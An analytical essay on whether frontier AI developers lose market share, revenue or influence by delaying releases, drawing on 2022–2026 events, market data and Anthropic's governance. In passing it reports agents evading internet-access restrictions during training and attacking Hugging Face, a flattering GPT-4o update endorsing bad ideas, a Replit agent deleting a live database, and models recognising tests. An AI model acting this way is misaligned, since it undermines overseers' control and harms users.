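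The loop may be getting stronger as AI models do more of the work of building new models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though the amount of code is a poor measure of progress. METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Even a doubling of that pace would make a lead more valuable in 2026 than it was in 2022.

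### The chatbots of 2022 and 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, and that month Microsoft agreed to invest billions more in OpenAI. By mid-2023, Vipra and Korinek considered OpenAI the clear market leader.

Google could have released a chatbot like ChatGPT first. It had announced LaMDA, a model built for conversation, in May 2021 but hadn't released it to the general public, partly because such models made things up and could produce offensive text, and partly because it had a profitable search business to protect. After ChatGPT appeared, Google's managers declared a "code red". In February 2023 the company announced a chatbot called Bard, and its promotional material included a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope. Google opened Bard to the public in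 March. Bloomberg reported the following month that a senior manager had overruled staff who judged that Bard wasn't ready, though she said the decision to go ahead wasn't hers alone.

This was an incentive effect, but it also gave OpenAI more influence, because OpenAI's decision about its own product had largely determined when Google released one.

Anthropic had a version of Claude before ChatGPT came out but delayed its release by about six months, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations. Anthropic wasn't sure how safe the model was and didn't want to set off a race. It opened Claude to outside customers in March 2023, so without the delay Claude might have appeared in September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT. Amodei thought waiting had "real commercial consequences".

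He is probably right, but he gave no figures, and he had a reason to stress the sacrifice because the interviewer had just asked him to show that Anthropic's talk of its mission wasn't marketing. Amodei himself said only that Anthropic "arguably" had the chance to take ChatGPT's place.

Other companies released chatbots before OpenAI and gained much less. Meta put BlenderBot 3 online in August 2022, and Character.AI opened its service in September. Meta also released Galactica, a model for scientific writing, two weeks before ChatGPT, but withdrew the public version after three days because of criticism of its errors. Early release seems to have helped only when the product was good enough and easy enough to use. A LaMDA chatbot released in 2021 might have done as well as ChatGPT or as badly as Galactica.

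OpenAI was cautious with its strongest model, GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022. It spent more than six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Meanwhile, ChatGPT attracted its first 100 million users with a much less capable model, from a family that OpenAI already sold to developers. OpenAI gained its lead by releasing a weaker model in a convenient form, which anyone comparing the three companies' levels of caution could easily miss.

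### Did the companies that waited recover?

Google took about three years to recover most of its position. By December 2025, when OpenAI declared its own code red, Google's Gemini 3 model had outperformed GPT-5 on key tests and the Gemini app had 650 million monthly users, according to *AI Roundup 147* (2025). Google could withstand the delay because it had advertising revenue, its own chips and products that billions of people already used. A start-up that had waited as long might not have survived.

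Anthropic had none of these assets, so its growth is better evidence that a company can survive waiting. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July. Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026) puts it at about $19 billion by March 2026, compared with $25 billion at OpenAI, and judges that Anthropic's revenue was growing faster. Anthropic's revenue had grown more than thirteenfold in a year.

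Most of Anthropic's revenue came from companies that built its models into their own products. In Tech Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Takes Subtle Shots at OpenAI, Google* (2025), Amodei says Anthropic hadn't needed a code red because it focused on businesses. Missing the consumer market may have helped Anthropic. OpenAI was losing money on its consumers in March 2026 because it subsidized their use. *AI Roundup 147* reports that Anthropic earned 2.1 times as much revenue as OpenAI for each dollar it spent on computing.

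But ChatGPT was still the most popular chatbot among consumers more than three years after its release, even after rivals had matched or beaten its models. People tend to keep using a product they know, and many have years of conversations stored in it. If the delay did Anthropic lasting harm, it was most likely in consumer chat. If Anthropic had released Claude in September 2022, it might now have both groups of customers, or it might have spent its money on free users and neglected programmers.

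Businesses switch more easily because they can use routing services, which connect a customer to many developers' models and choose one for each request. An Axios reporter who tried one of these services for *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026) was using a DeepSeek model in under 30 seconds. Executives at several of the largest American companies told Axios they didn't want to settle on a single model yet.

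Usage can shift quickly on OpenRouter, a routing service that offers more than 400 models and publishes usage figures. Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026) ranks xAI first by volume for three months in late 2025, then outside the top five. Chinese developers' share of use rose from between 6% and 13% in February 2026, according to Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, to almost two-thirds by July. Their share of spending is smaller because many of their models are much cheaper than American ones. Even so, latecomers took most of this market's volume from the developers that entered it first within months.

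The technical lead has also changed hands since 2023, when OpenAI held it. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 in March 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes. Google moved ahead on many tests in late 2025, and Anthropic's Mythos surpassed earlier models in computer security in early 2026. Siegler (2026) judged in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that Google had fallen behind again by August 2026. If the loop were as strong as the natural monopoly argument implies, OpenAI should have extended its lead.

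However, the three leading companies are the same ones that Vipra and Korinek named in mid-2023. An early start may protect the leading group from newcomers more than it protects any one member from the others. A latecomer needs billions of dollars before it can compete, whereas a company already in the group can lose its lead and still pay for another attempt. If so, waiting six months would do little harm to a developer inside the group but could keep out one still trying to join.

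Competition therefore seems to have favoured OpenAI first and Anthropic later. In the months after ChatGPT's release, influence moved towards OpenAI, which had released first. In 2025 and early 2026, revenue grew faster at Anthropic, which had waited. Amodei called the two companies' history "almost a side-by-side experiment", but they also differed in their customers, products and investors, and by 2026 it was no longer obvious which was more careful.

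### What developers held back in 2026

All three companies paused work or restricted a model in 2026.

| When | Developer | What it held back | What it released |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General access to Mythos | Fable 5, a similar model with strong safeguards, in June |
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September |
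| Late September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, and GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October | GPT-6 Astra, earlier that month |
| From 30 September | Google | Wide access to Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Neon, on 18 November |
| November to January | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November |

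Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected organisations, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic's Fable 5 was the first model of that class released to the public, as thezvi's *AI #172* noted at the time. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

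That is plausible as a statement about technology, but there is little sign that customers left. Vercel, which provides tools for software developers, runs its own routing service. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic had more than 60% of spending on this service in every month from December 2025 to July 2026, including all the months when it was withholding Mythos. Anthropic's share also stayed above 60% when the public lost access to Fable 5 for a time soon after its launch.

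In July Anthropic had 65.1% of the spending on Vercel's service and 30% of the token volume, so its customers paid more than four times as much per token as other developers' customers. They could have switched in minutes and saved money, so they presumably stayed because they preferred the models Anthropic was still selling. A wider release of Mythos might have raised Anthropic's share of spending further, but on this evidence the delay didn't shrink it.

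OpenAI's pauses followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July and a second incident on 20 September, when an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because of concerns raised by its researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale only weeks before, so OpenAI had a new product to offer while it held back the next one.

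On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would wait until January to begin pretraining its next model, which it had planned to do in November. The delay would last six weeks or more. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its abilities. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted better security and closer alignment of the model's behaviour with human intentions, and that he would extend the delay if progress was too slow. He called six weeks "substantial", since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (WPXI); it would be about half of a three-month lead.

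The actual loss is probably smaller. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic continued its smaller experiments, which Amodei expected to make up some of the lost time. Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. But it accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company's October prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month.

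Anthropic promised not to use a new frontier model for research on more capable models during its first two weeks. This weakens the feedback loop in which having a better model helps a company build the next one. The rule exempts work on safety and security, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify.

These developers all kept selling AI, so the events of 2026 can show at most what a developer loses by holding back one model while selling others, a much milder test than Google and Anthropic faced in 2022.

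### Google's lead on OpenRouter

The day before Anthropic's announcement, waiting appeared to have hurt the company. On that day, Sunday 29 November, OpenRouter's customers spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time that year. Google received 51.5% of what they spent on the two companies' models, up from about a quarter a month earlier.

Unless November was exceptional, Anthropic's sales on OpenRouter had fallen along with its share. That share had dropped from about 75% of the pair's total to 48.5%, so the total would have had to grow by 55% in a month for Anthropic's sales to hold steady. EconoTimes reports that all spending on the platform rose 7.6-fold between early January and mid-November, or a little over 20% a month.

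The delay is still unlikely to have caused the rise. EconoTimes dates Google's lead to 30 November, not 29 November, but either way nearly all of the rise came before Anthropic's announcement. A customer who read the prospectus in October could have known about a delay, but a developer that puts off pretraining in November loses a model it would have sold months later. Every Claude model on sale in October could still be on sale in November, along with two new ones.

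Gemini 4 Neon better explains the growth in revenue from Antigravity, Google's programming tool. Zonebourse (2026) describes Neon as a model for programming and autonomous agents, the kind of work many businesses buy Claude for, priced 25% below Claude Opus 5.5. The research firm TickerTrends estimated that Antigravity's revenue grew by about 6% a week before Neon's launch and 21% a week afterwards. Two weeks at each rate would give total growth of about 65%, close to TickerTrends' estimate for the four weeks. The increase therefore seems to have come with the launch, although Google may also have advertised the tool more heavily at the same time.

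Google was also holding back Argon, which it had announced with restricted access seven weeks before launching Neon. If customers had been punishing caution, Google would have been an odd choice. It seems more likely that they wanted a good programming model at a lower price and didn't much care what either company withheld.

The lead may mean little because it was reported for only one day. That day was the Sunday after Thanksgiving, when many American office workers were away, so hobbyists and customers in other countries may have made up an unusually large share of the spending. New models can also shift usage on OpenRouter in either direction. Global Times reported that in one week of October, two weeks after its launch, use of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had doubled.

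OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) estimates that its annualised revenue was about $140 million in July 2026, and Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics* puts its fee at 5% to 5.5% of what customers spend. These figures imply that customers spend $2.5 billion to $2.8 billion a year through OpenRouter on all developers' models, while Anthropic alone was earning at an annual rate of $19 billion in March. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they already use a service that makes switching models easy. Journal du Net found that OpenAI had not ranked first on the platform by volume in any month of the past year, probably because its customers mostly buy from it directly.

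Google has a much smaller share of large companies' spending. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of what they spend on access to AI models through an API (a connection from their own software), while Google receives 9%. If we count only Anthropic and Google, as in the OpenRouter figure, Google's share is 14% instead of 51.5%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it benefits if others believe that Anthropic dominates. But Vercel's figures, which don't come from an Anthropic investor, also put Anthropic far ahead in July.

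Large companies usually take longer to change suppliers, so these figures may not reflect Neon yet. If Google's share of enterprise spending rises in 2027, that would suggest that OpenRouter's customers switched early and weren't just unusual, but it wouldn't show that Anthropic's delay caused the rise.

### Do companies pause when they can afford to?

A company's market position may lead it to pause, rather than the pause changing its position. A company that is ahead can wait without immediately losing its lead. Anthropic held Mythos back when, by Amodei's account, it had a lead of several months, and it promises in its policy to delay unilaterally only when it has a significant lead. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a bigger advantage also takes more precautions. A company that has just been overtaken may also lose little by pausing, because its next model was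 unlikely to regain the lead and it could use the time to prepare a stronger one.

Comparing companies' positions before and after they pause would be misleading if their positions affected when they paused. Suppose three developers are equally likely to rank first, second or third each quarter, whatever their ranks in the previous one, and a developer pauses only when it's in the lead. It would lose the lead after two-thirds of its pauses even if pausing had no effect. If developers paused only when they were in last place, they would move up after two-thirds of pauses, and waiting would look like a good strategy.

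The events of 2026 fit the first half of this explanation better than the second. When Anthropic disclosed its delay in October, Neon hadn't come out and Anthropic was still receiving about three-quarters of the pair's spending on OpenRouter, so it can't have been reacting to Google's success in November. OpenAI's pauses came so soon after its agents' attacks that its market position probably doesn't fully explain them, though the launch of Astra may have made the September pause easier.

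Siegler lists less flattering explanations that had been circulating since the summer. The leading developers might want rules that would keep out newcomers, they might be cutting their spending before selling shares to the public, or they might have run out of computing power. If a company would have been short of chips anyway, it lost nothing by pausing, and its later results would not show how much a company loses by being cautious.

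Customers could also react to a pledge to slow down before any product is late. In September, Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges had worried some start-ups that buy from them. A business that builds its product on one developer's models has reason to fear that the developer will fall behind. But switching takes much more effort than worrying, and neither OpenRouter's nor Menlo's figures can show whether these customers left.

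### What would tell the explanations apart

OpenRouter's own records would do much to explain Google's gain in November. Each customer's daily spending on each developer's models would show whether and when the people who left Claude moved to Neon. If Neon's price and quality drew them, most of the movement should have come after 18 November and in programming work. If they were avoiding a company that had slowed down, they should also have moved to OpenAI, DeepSeek and others, in all kinds of work and regardless of price. Long-term contracts would be even more informative, because a buyer who signs for three years cares more about the next model than one who pays by the token.

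To estimate how much influence developers generally lose by pausing, researchers would need a list of planned and actual release dates for every frontier developer, with the reason for each delay and the developer's position when it made the decision. Developers have these records but publish few of them. Researchers could then compare developers that paused with similarly placed ones that didn't, and track their revenue, computing power, staff and access to officials for a year or more. A developer could lose influence without losing revenue if, for example, it kept its customers but its best researchers left for a company that was still training larger models.

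Delays that nobody chose would give the best evidence of how much influence a company loses by releasing late. If a late shipment of chips or a fire at a data centre delayed a release by two months, the developer's confidence in its lead couldn't have caused the delay. Comparing these companies with their rivals would therefore give a cleaner estimate of the effect of lost time. That estimate would exclude any goodwill a company earns by waiting on purpose, which researchers could estimate separately by comparing accidental delays with deliberate ones of the same length.

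## What do customers, investors and governments reward?

A developer that deliberately holds back a model earns goodwill only from people who notice and care. If few do, visible care adds almost no profit (v is near zero in the inequality for when haste is profitable), and a careful developer has to recover the cost of waiting some other way.

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained why buyers won't pay for quality they can't observe. The owner of a used car knows whether it is good or a "lemon", but a buyer doesn't, so both kinds sell for the same price. That price reflects the average car, so it is less than a good one is worth. Owners of good cars therefore keep them, which lowers the average quality of the cars for sale, and the price falls further.

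Suppose customers can't tell a careful developer's model from a hasty developer's. The careful developer spends 105 per customer, including testing, and customers would pay 120 for a model they knew was well tested. The hasty developer spends 70, and customers would knowingly pay 80 for its model. If half the models on sale are of each kind, customers offer the average value, 100, and the careful developer loses 5 on every sale. It may leave the market, which is a selection effect, or drop its testing, which is an incentive effect. Either way, only untested models remain and the price falls to 80, although the customer and the careful developer would both have gained from a sale of the tested model at 110.

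Akerlof suggested guarantees, brand names and licences as remedies. A guarantee against catastrophe would be hard to honour. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic conceded that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Brand names work where repeated use reveals quality. But a product with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one, so a good record is weak evidence that it's safe.

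### What buyers can see

A customer can compare models' prices, time their answers and try them on real work in an afternoon. Judging their reliability takes a few weeks. Customers can barely tell how well a developer tests its models before release, even when the developer publishes its rules.

Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without fully keeping that promise, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy did define which capabilities would require the fourth. The main version history didn't flag the dropped promise. A marked-up PDF linked from the same page discussed it, but few people choosing a coding assistant would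 read that document.

Akerlof assumed that sellers know the quality of what they sell, but Anthropic isn't sure how safe its models are. It said in a draft of its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders, that models may recognise when they are being tested, which limits its ability to assess their safety (Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). A developer could therefore sincerely advertise a model as safe and be wrong, which gives buyers a reason to discount even honest claims.

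Making safety visible helps only if buyers value safety. In a 2020 experiment, Shane Johnson and colleagues asked people to choose between internet-connected devices that differed in price, features and security labels. People were more likely to choose a device with a label, unless the label implied weak security. For two of the labels, they were willing to pay as much for security as for premium features. However, the choices were hypothetical, and a hacked camera mainly harms the person who bought it. Akerlof's buyers also want a good car for themselves. Someone choosing an AI model might pay much less to prevent a harm that would fall mostly on strangers, even if the developer labelled the model's safety clearly.

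### Customers

Customers have sometimes rewarded a trait that a developer considered a fault. In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a trial liked the new version, so OpenAI released it. The updated model flattered people so much that it endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later said it had relied too heavily on users' short-term reactions.

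That August OpenAI launched GPT-5, which it had trained to be less flattering, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users attached to the older model's warmth protested, and in less than a week OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. People also complained about GPT-5's short answers, its usage limits and losing a familiar tool without notice, so the protest wasn't purely a revolt against caution. The protesters may also have been a small minority. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, though most users no longer had the option. Still, the August protest shows that a vocal group can quickly reverse a product decision. No comparable group of customers has protested that a developer tested a model too little.

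Businesses care more about whether a model does its job. Amodei has argued that enterprises want models that are easy to control and understand, so safety and commercial success go together (Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025)). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible for faults that hurt the customer, because customers already want those fixed. In July 2025, an AI agent made by Replit, whose tools write software from plain-English instructions, deleted a customer's live database. The customer complained publicly, and Replit quickly began separating test databases from live ones.

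Replit is also a customer of the frontier developers, and it reportedly moved spending from Anthropic to OpenAI over price. A company that resells a model's work pays for every token its users consume, so a cheaper model of similar quality raises its profits. The move suggests that Replit didn't consider Anthropic's caution worth the difference in price. It doesn't show that Replit disliked the caution, but the effect on Anthropic's revenue is the same.

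Anthropic's third quarter of 2026, weak by its own standards, supports the same conclusion. Revenue rose 45% in three months to $16.8 billion, which thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* describes as disappointing. It attributes the slowdown mainly to the quality of the models, saying that people disliked several versions of Opus and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. It also mentions customers' concerns about data retention with Fable. Those concerns involve trust, but in how the customer's own data is handled. Claude's share of enterprise spending suggests that large businesses pay a premium for it, and they seem to be paying for capable, dependable work.

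Amodei himself describes a weaker effect from customers than from recruits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. He says a similar dynamic "sometimes" occurs with customers. If he is right, a cautious developer may gain more influence through the researchers it can hire than through the products it sells. Recruits can ask future colleagues how the company tests its models, which most customers can't do.

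### Investors

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that new models drive its customers' usage and therefore its revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. It also warned that safety measures could slow its gains in capability. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, but believed that "the market will reward it". In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic devoted to AI research.

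A company that earns its revenue from new models loses more by delaying one than a company whose old products keep selling. Contracts for computing power add to the pressure to release. The *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by thezvi, reported that Anthropic had about $450 billion of cloud agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel. They include $111 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31 billion for Microsoft, payable "regardless of actual usage". Anthropic also agreed to pay Elon Musk's SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029. That comes to about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December 2026 (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*).

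Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged $5.6 billion a month, so the SpaceXAI payments alone would take 55% of revenue at that level. Over a six-week delay, they would total about $4.3 billion. That money isn't wasted if the chips serve customers or run smaller experiments in the meantime. Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before it sold shares to the public. It could therefore afford a short delay in training, but the contracts would make a long halt in sales very expensive.

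Investors also put pressure on developers. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that developers preparing to sell shares faced pressure to justify their valuations with steadily better models and to keep customers from switching to open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can be cheaper to run. An investor who expects a large return within a few years has little reason to back a developer that is safer but has fallen behind.

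Investors have another reason to undervalue one company's precautions. Anthropic warned that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its own business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Suppose five equally large developers each have a 2% chance of causing such an incident in a year, independently of one another. An investor in one of them faces a 9.6% chance that at least one incident occurs. If that developer spends enough to halve its own risk, the overall chance falls only to 8.7%. Its shareholders pay the whole cost of the precaution but remain exposed to incidents at the other four companies. They could gain more from rules that bind all five.

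The listing raised a record $93.5 billion before costs, even though 93 of the 335 pages in its filing covered risks. Investors may have thought the dangers were unlikely or already reflected in the price. Some may have reasoned that their choice of shares wouldn't matter in the worst case.

### What the share price can tell us

In November 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to list its shares, which let outsiders watch a market price respond to news about one developer's safety. Such news came twice within two weeks of the listing. On 24 November Axios reported on safety fears among staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, and six days later Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model.

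| Date | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | First day of trading, after an offer price of $83 | Closed at $97.17 |
| 24 November | Report on staff concerns | Fell to about $76 during the day |
| 27 November | Last session before the announcement | Closed at $91.88 |
| 30 November | Announcement of the delay | Closed at $106.45 |
| 3 December | No comparable safety news | Closed at $121.04 |

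Anthropic's share price is weak evidence that investors feared a dangerous company and then rewarded a careful one. The shares had already slipped below $83 before the market opened on 24 November, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. Technology shares had been falling for weeks, and Nvidia lost 14% on the previous Friday (Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* points to other possible causes. A filing late on 23 November showed that Dario Amodei and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, had each sold shares worth over $280 million. Nvidia had also just reinstated as chief executive Jensen Huang, an advocate of open-weight models. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below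 $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) says that the cause of the fall was not immediately clear.

The rise of 15.9% on 30 November is just as hard to interpret. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic hadn't confirmed the rumours and some experts doubted them, but traders may have believed them. Shares in computer security companies also jumped that day, with Palo Alto Networks up 10.1% (*Anthropic-Aktie* (2026)). The index company MSCI was also due to add Anthropic to its global indexes after the market closed, which would oblige funds that track them to buy the shares (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Record IPO Pop Has Vanished*).

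The recovery had also begun before Amodei's announcement. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) notes that the shares closed below $83 on 25 November. They closed at $91.88 in the next session, a gain of more than 10%.

Large daily swings were almost normal for the company. On 24 November the prices of options on Anthropic's shares implied a volatility of 96% a year, or about 6% a day (96 divided by the square root of 252 trading days). A rise of 15.9% is 2.6 times that, so something other than ordinary noise probably caused it, but we can't tell what from the size of the move.

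It isn't clear what traders thought they had learned. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* described a pause in general releases, whereas ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model* (2026) described a delay in training. Amodei's essay also proposed a law that would slow every frontier developer. Investors might have welcomed such a law because it would protect the leader, even if they didn't care whether Anthropic's models became safer.

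To measure how investors value caution, researchers would need many announcements from several listed developers. They would compare each company's return with the return on similar shares that day, and exclude cases where other important news came out. So far there is only one listed frontier developer and one announced delay. The share price still counts against the claim that investors always punish a developer for slowing down, since they could have sold on 30 November. An analyst at the investment bank Baird who began covering Anthropic that week recommended buying it (MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026)).

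### Governments

Governments buy AI as well as regulate it, and the largest public dispute over a purchase was about how the buyer could use the product. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Early in 2026 the Pentagon insisted that its suppliers allow all lawful uses, arguing that a private company shouldn't have a veto over military decisions. Anthropic answered that the models weren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the law didn't yet account for the surveillance that AI made possible.

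Anthropic refused to give way by the Pentagon's deadline of 27 February. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The United States had previously used that label only for companies with links to foreign adversaries. The designation would put far more than one contract at risk, because defence contractors would not be able to use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

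Rivals gained the business. xAI had already agreed to let the military use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the deadline. Influence over military AI therefore moved away from the company that had insisted on its limits, but it is less certain that it moved to a company with looser ones. OpenAI said its contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it strengthened the surveillance wording after critics said the first version left gaps. The Pentagon may have objected less to the limits themselves than to a supplier claiming the right to enforce them beyond what the law required.

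Many consumers took Anthropic's side. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend, and the research firm Sensor Tower estimated that people removed ChatGPT from their phones at almost four times the previous day's rate. That could still be a small share of users. If one in a thousand removes an app on a normal day, a fourfold increase means four in a thousand. Downloading Claude also cost nothing, and ChatGPT remained the most popular chatbot. Still, consumers who can't judge a safety test could understand a public refusal to build surveillance tools.

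Anthropic sued in March, and on 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. But on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation, made under another law, while it considered the case. Neither ruling settled whether the Pentagon could treat an American supplier this way.

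The lost contract was worth at most about 1% of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026. Annualised revenue grew from about $19 billion in March to $67 billion based on third-quarter revenue, so the designation didn't stop other customers from buying, though revenue might have grown faster without it. A developer that depended on military sales could not have refused so easily. Anthropic's relations with the White House also recovered somewhat. Scripps News reports that it was among the companies that later signed an agreement with Trump to police their own models.

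Limiting how a model is used is different from being cautious about releasing it. A developer can release models quickly and still forbid their use in autonomous weapons, or test for months and then sell to anyone. The Pentagon didn't punish Anthropic for being slow, so the dispute is poor evidence that governments prefer hasty developers. Trump's statements are more direct evidence, such as his post that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", which Mills quotes. But he was expressing a general preference for speed, not choosing a supplier because it had released a model sooner.

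### Which kinds of caution pay

| Group | Rewards | Mostly ignores | Punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Reliability, protection of their own data and some conspicuous refusals | Testing they can't see and catastrophic risk to others | High prices and the loss of features they like |
| Investors | Precautions that protect revenue | Harm the company won't have to pay for | Probably long halts in sales, though not necessarily short delays |
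| Governments as buyers | Suppliers that accept their terms | Release delays, in the Pentagon dispute | Limits on uses they want |

The entries for customers have the most evidence, but it is largely individual cases. The entries for investors rely more on what Anthropic told investors than on how investors have behaved. One government's dispute with one supplier can't establish what governments generally do.

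If these judgements are roughly right, competition favours developers whose precautions buyers can see and benefit from, but gives little support to precautions that protect everybody else. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when people are rewarded only for the parts of a job that others can measure, they tend to neglect the rest. Similarly, a developer could gain customers by making its products dependable and refusing unpopular contracts, while shortening the tests that nobody outside the company sees. It would grow, and its reputation for safety might improve, even though its decision-makers were less careful about catastrophic risk than those at a rival that lost ground.

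## Can laws, company charters or agreements change who comes out ahead?

If customers and investors reward haste, replacing a hasty chief executive helps only until another firm acts just as hastily. Take the three equal firms from the earlier example, with release delays of zero, two and four months and growth factors of 1.5, 1.2 and 0.9. Suppose firm A appoints a chief executive as careful as firm C's and so grows as slowly as C. The average delay rises from 2.0 to 3.3 months, but firm B now grows fastest, and after ten periods the average falls to 2.2 months. That is still much longer than the 0.2 months it would have been under A's old leadership. But if a newcomer with no delay had also entered with 5% of the influence and grown as fast as A used to, the average after ten periods would be under one month.

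A lasting remedy therefore has to change what the market rewards or protect some decisions from market pressure. Laws and agreements between developers can change which conduct is profitable, but a company's charter can only make it easier for its leaders to do something unprofitable.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes an unusually elaborate charter. Like OpenAI, the company is a public benefit corporation, and its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly. It has five classes of shares, and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how long the special classes last.

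| Class | Who holds it | What it controls | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Choice of a majority of the directors | No expiry date |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes, including elections of the other directors | When fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days |
| E | Other employees | Certain limited matters | With class F |
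| A | Public investors and founders | At most 49.9% of general votes while class F exists | No expiry date |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Almost nothing | Generally becomes class A when sold to an outsider |

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They also have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* adds that they can't dismiss the chief executive themselves. But they can choose directors who would. The founders elect the remaining directors and decide most other shareholder votes. If a majority of the founders can't agree, their share is voted in the same proportions as the public's.

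According to thezvi, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If the founders and trustees disagree, the employees might therefore decide the outcome, as they did at OpenAI in 2023.

The trust has sometimes had less power in practice than on paper. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October, before the listing. The trust could fill four of the seven board seats, but one of the four was empty. Its three directors therefore couldn't outvote the two Amodeis and the director investors had elected, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trust's agreement isn't public, but loops presumes that it lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

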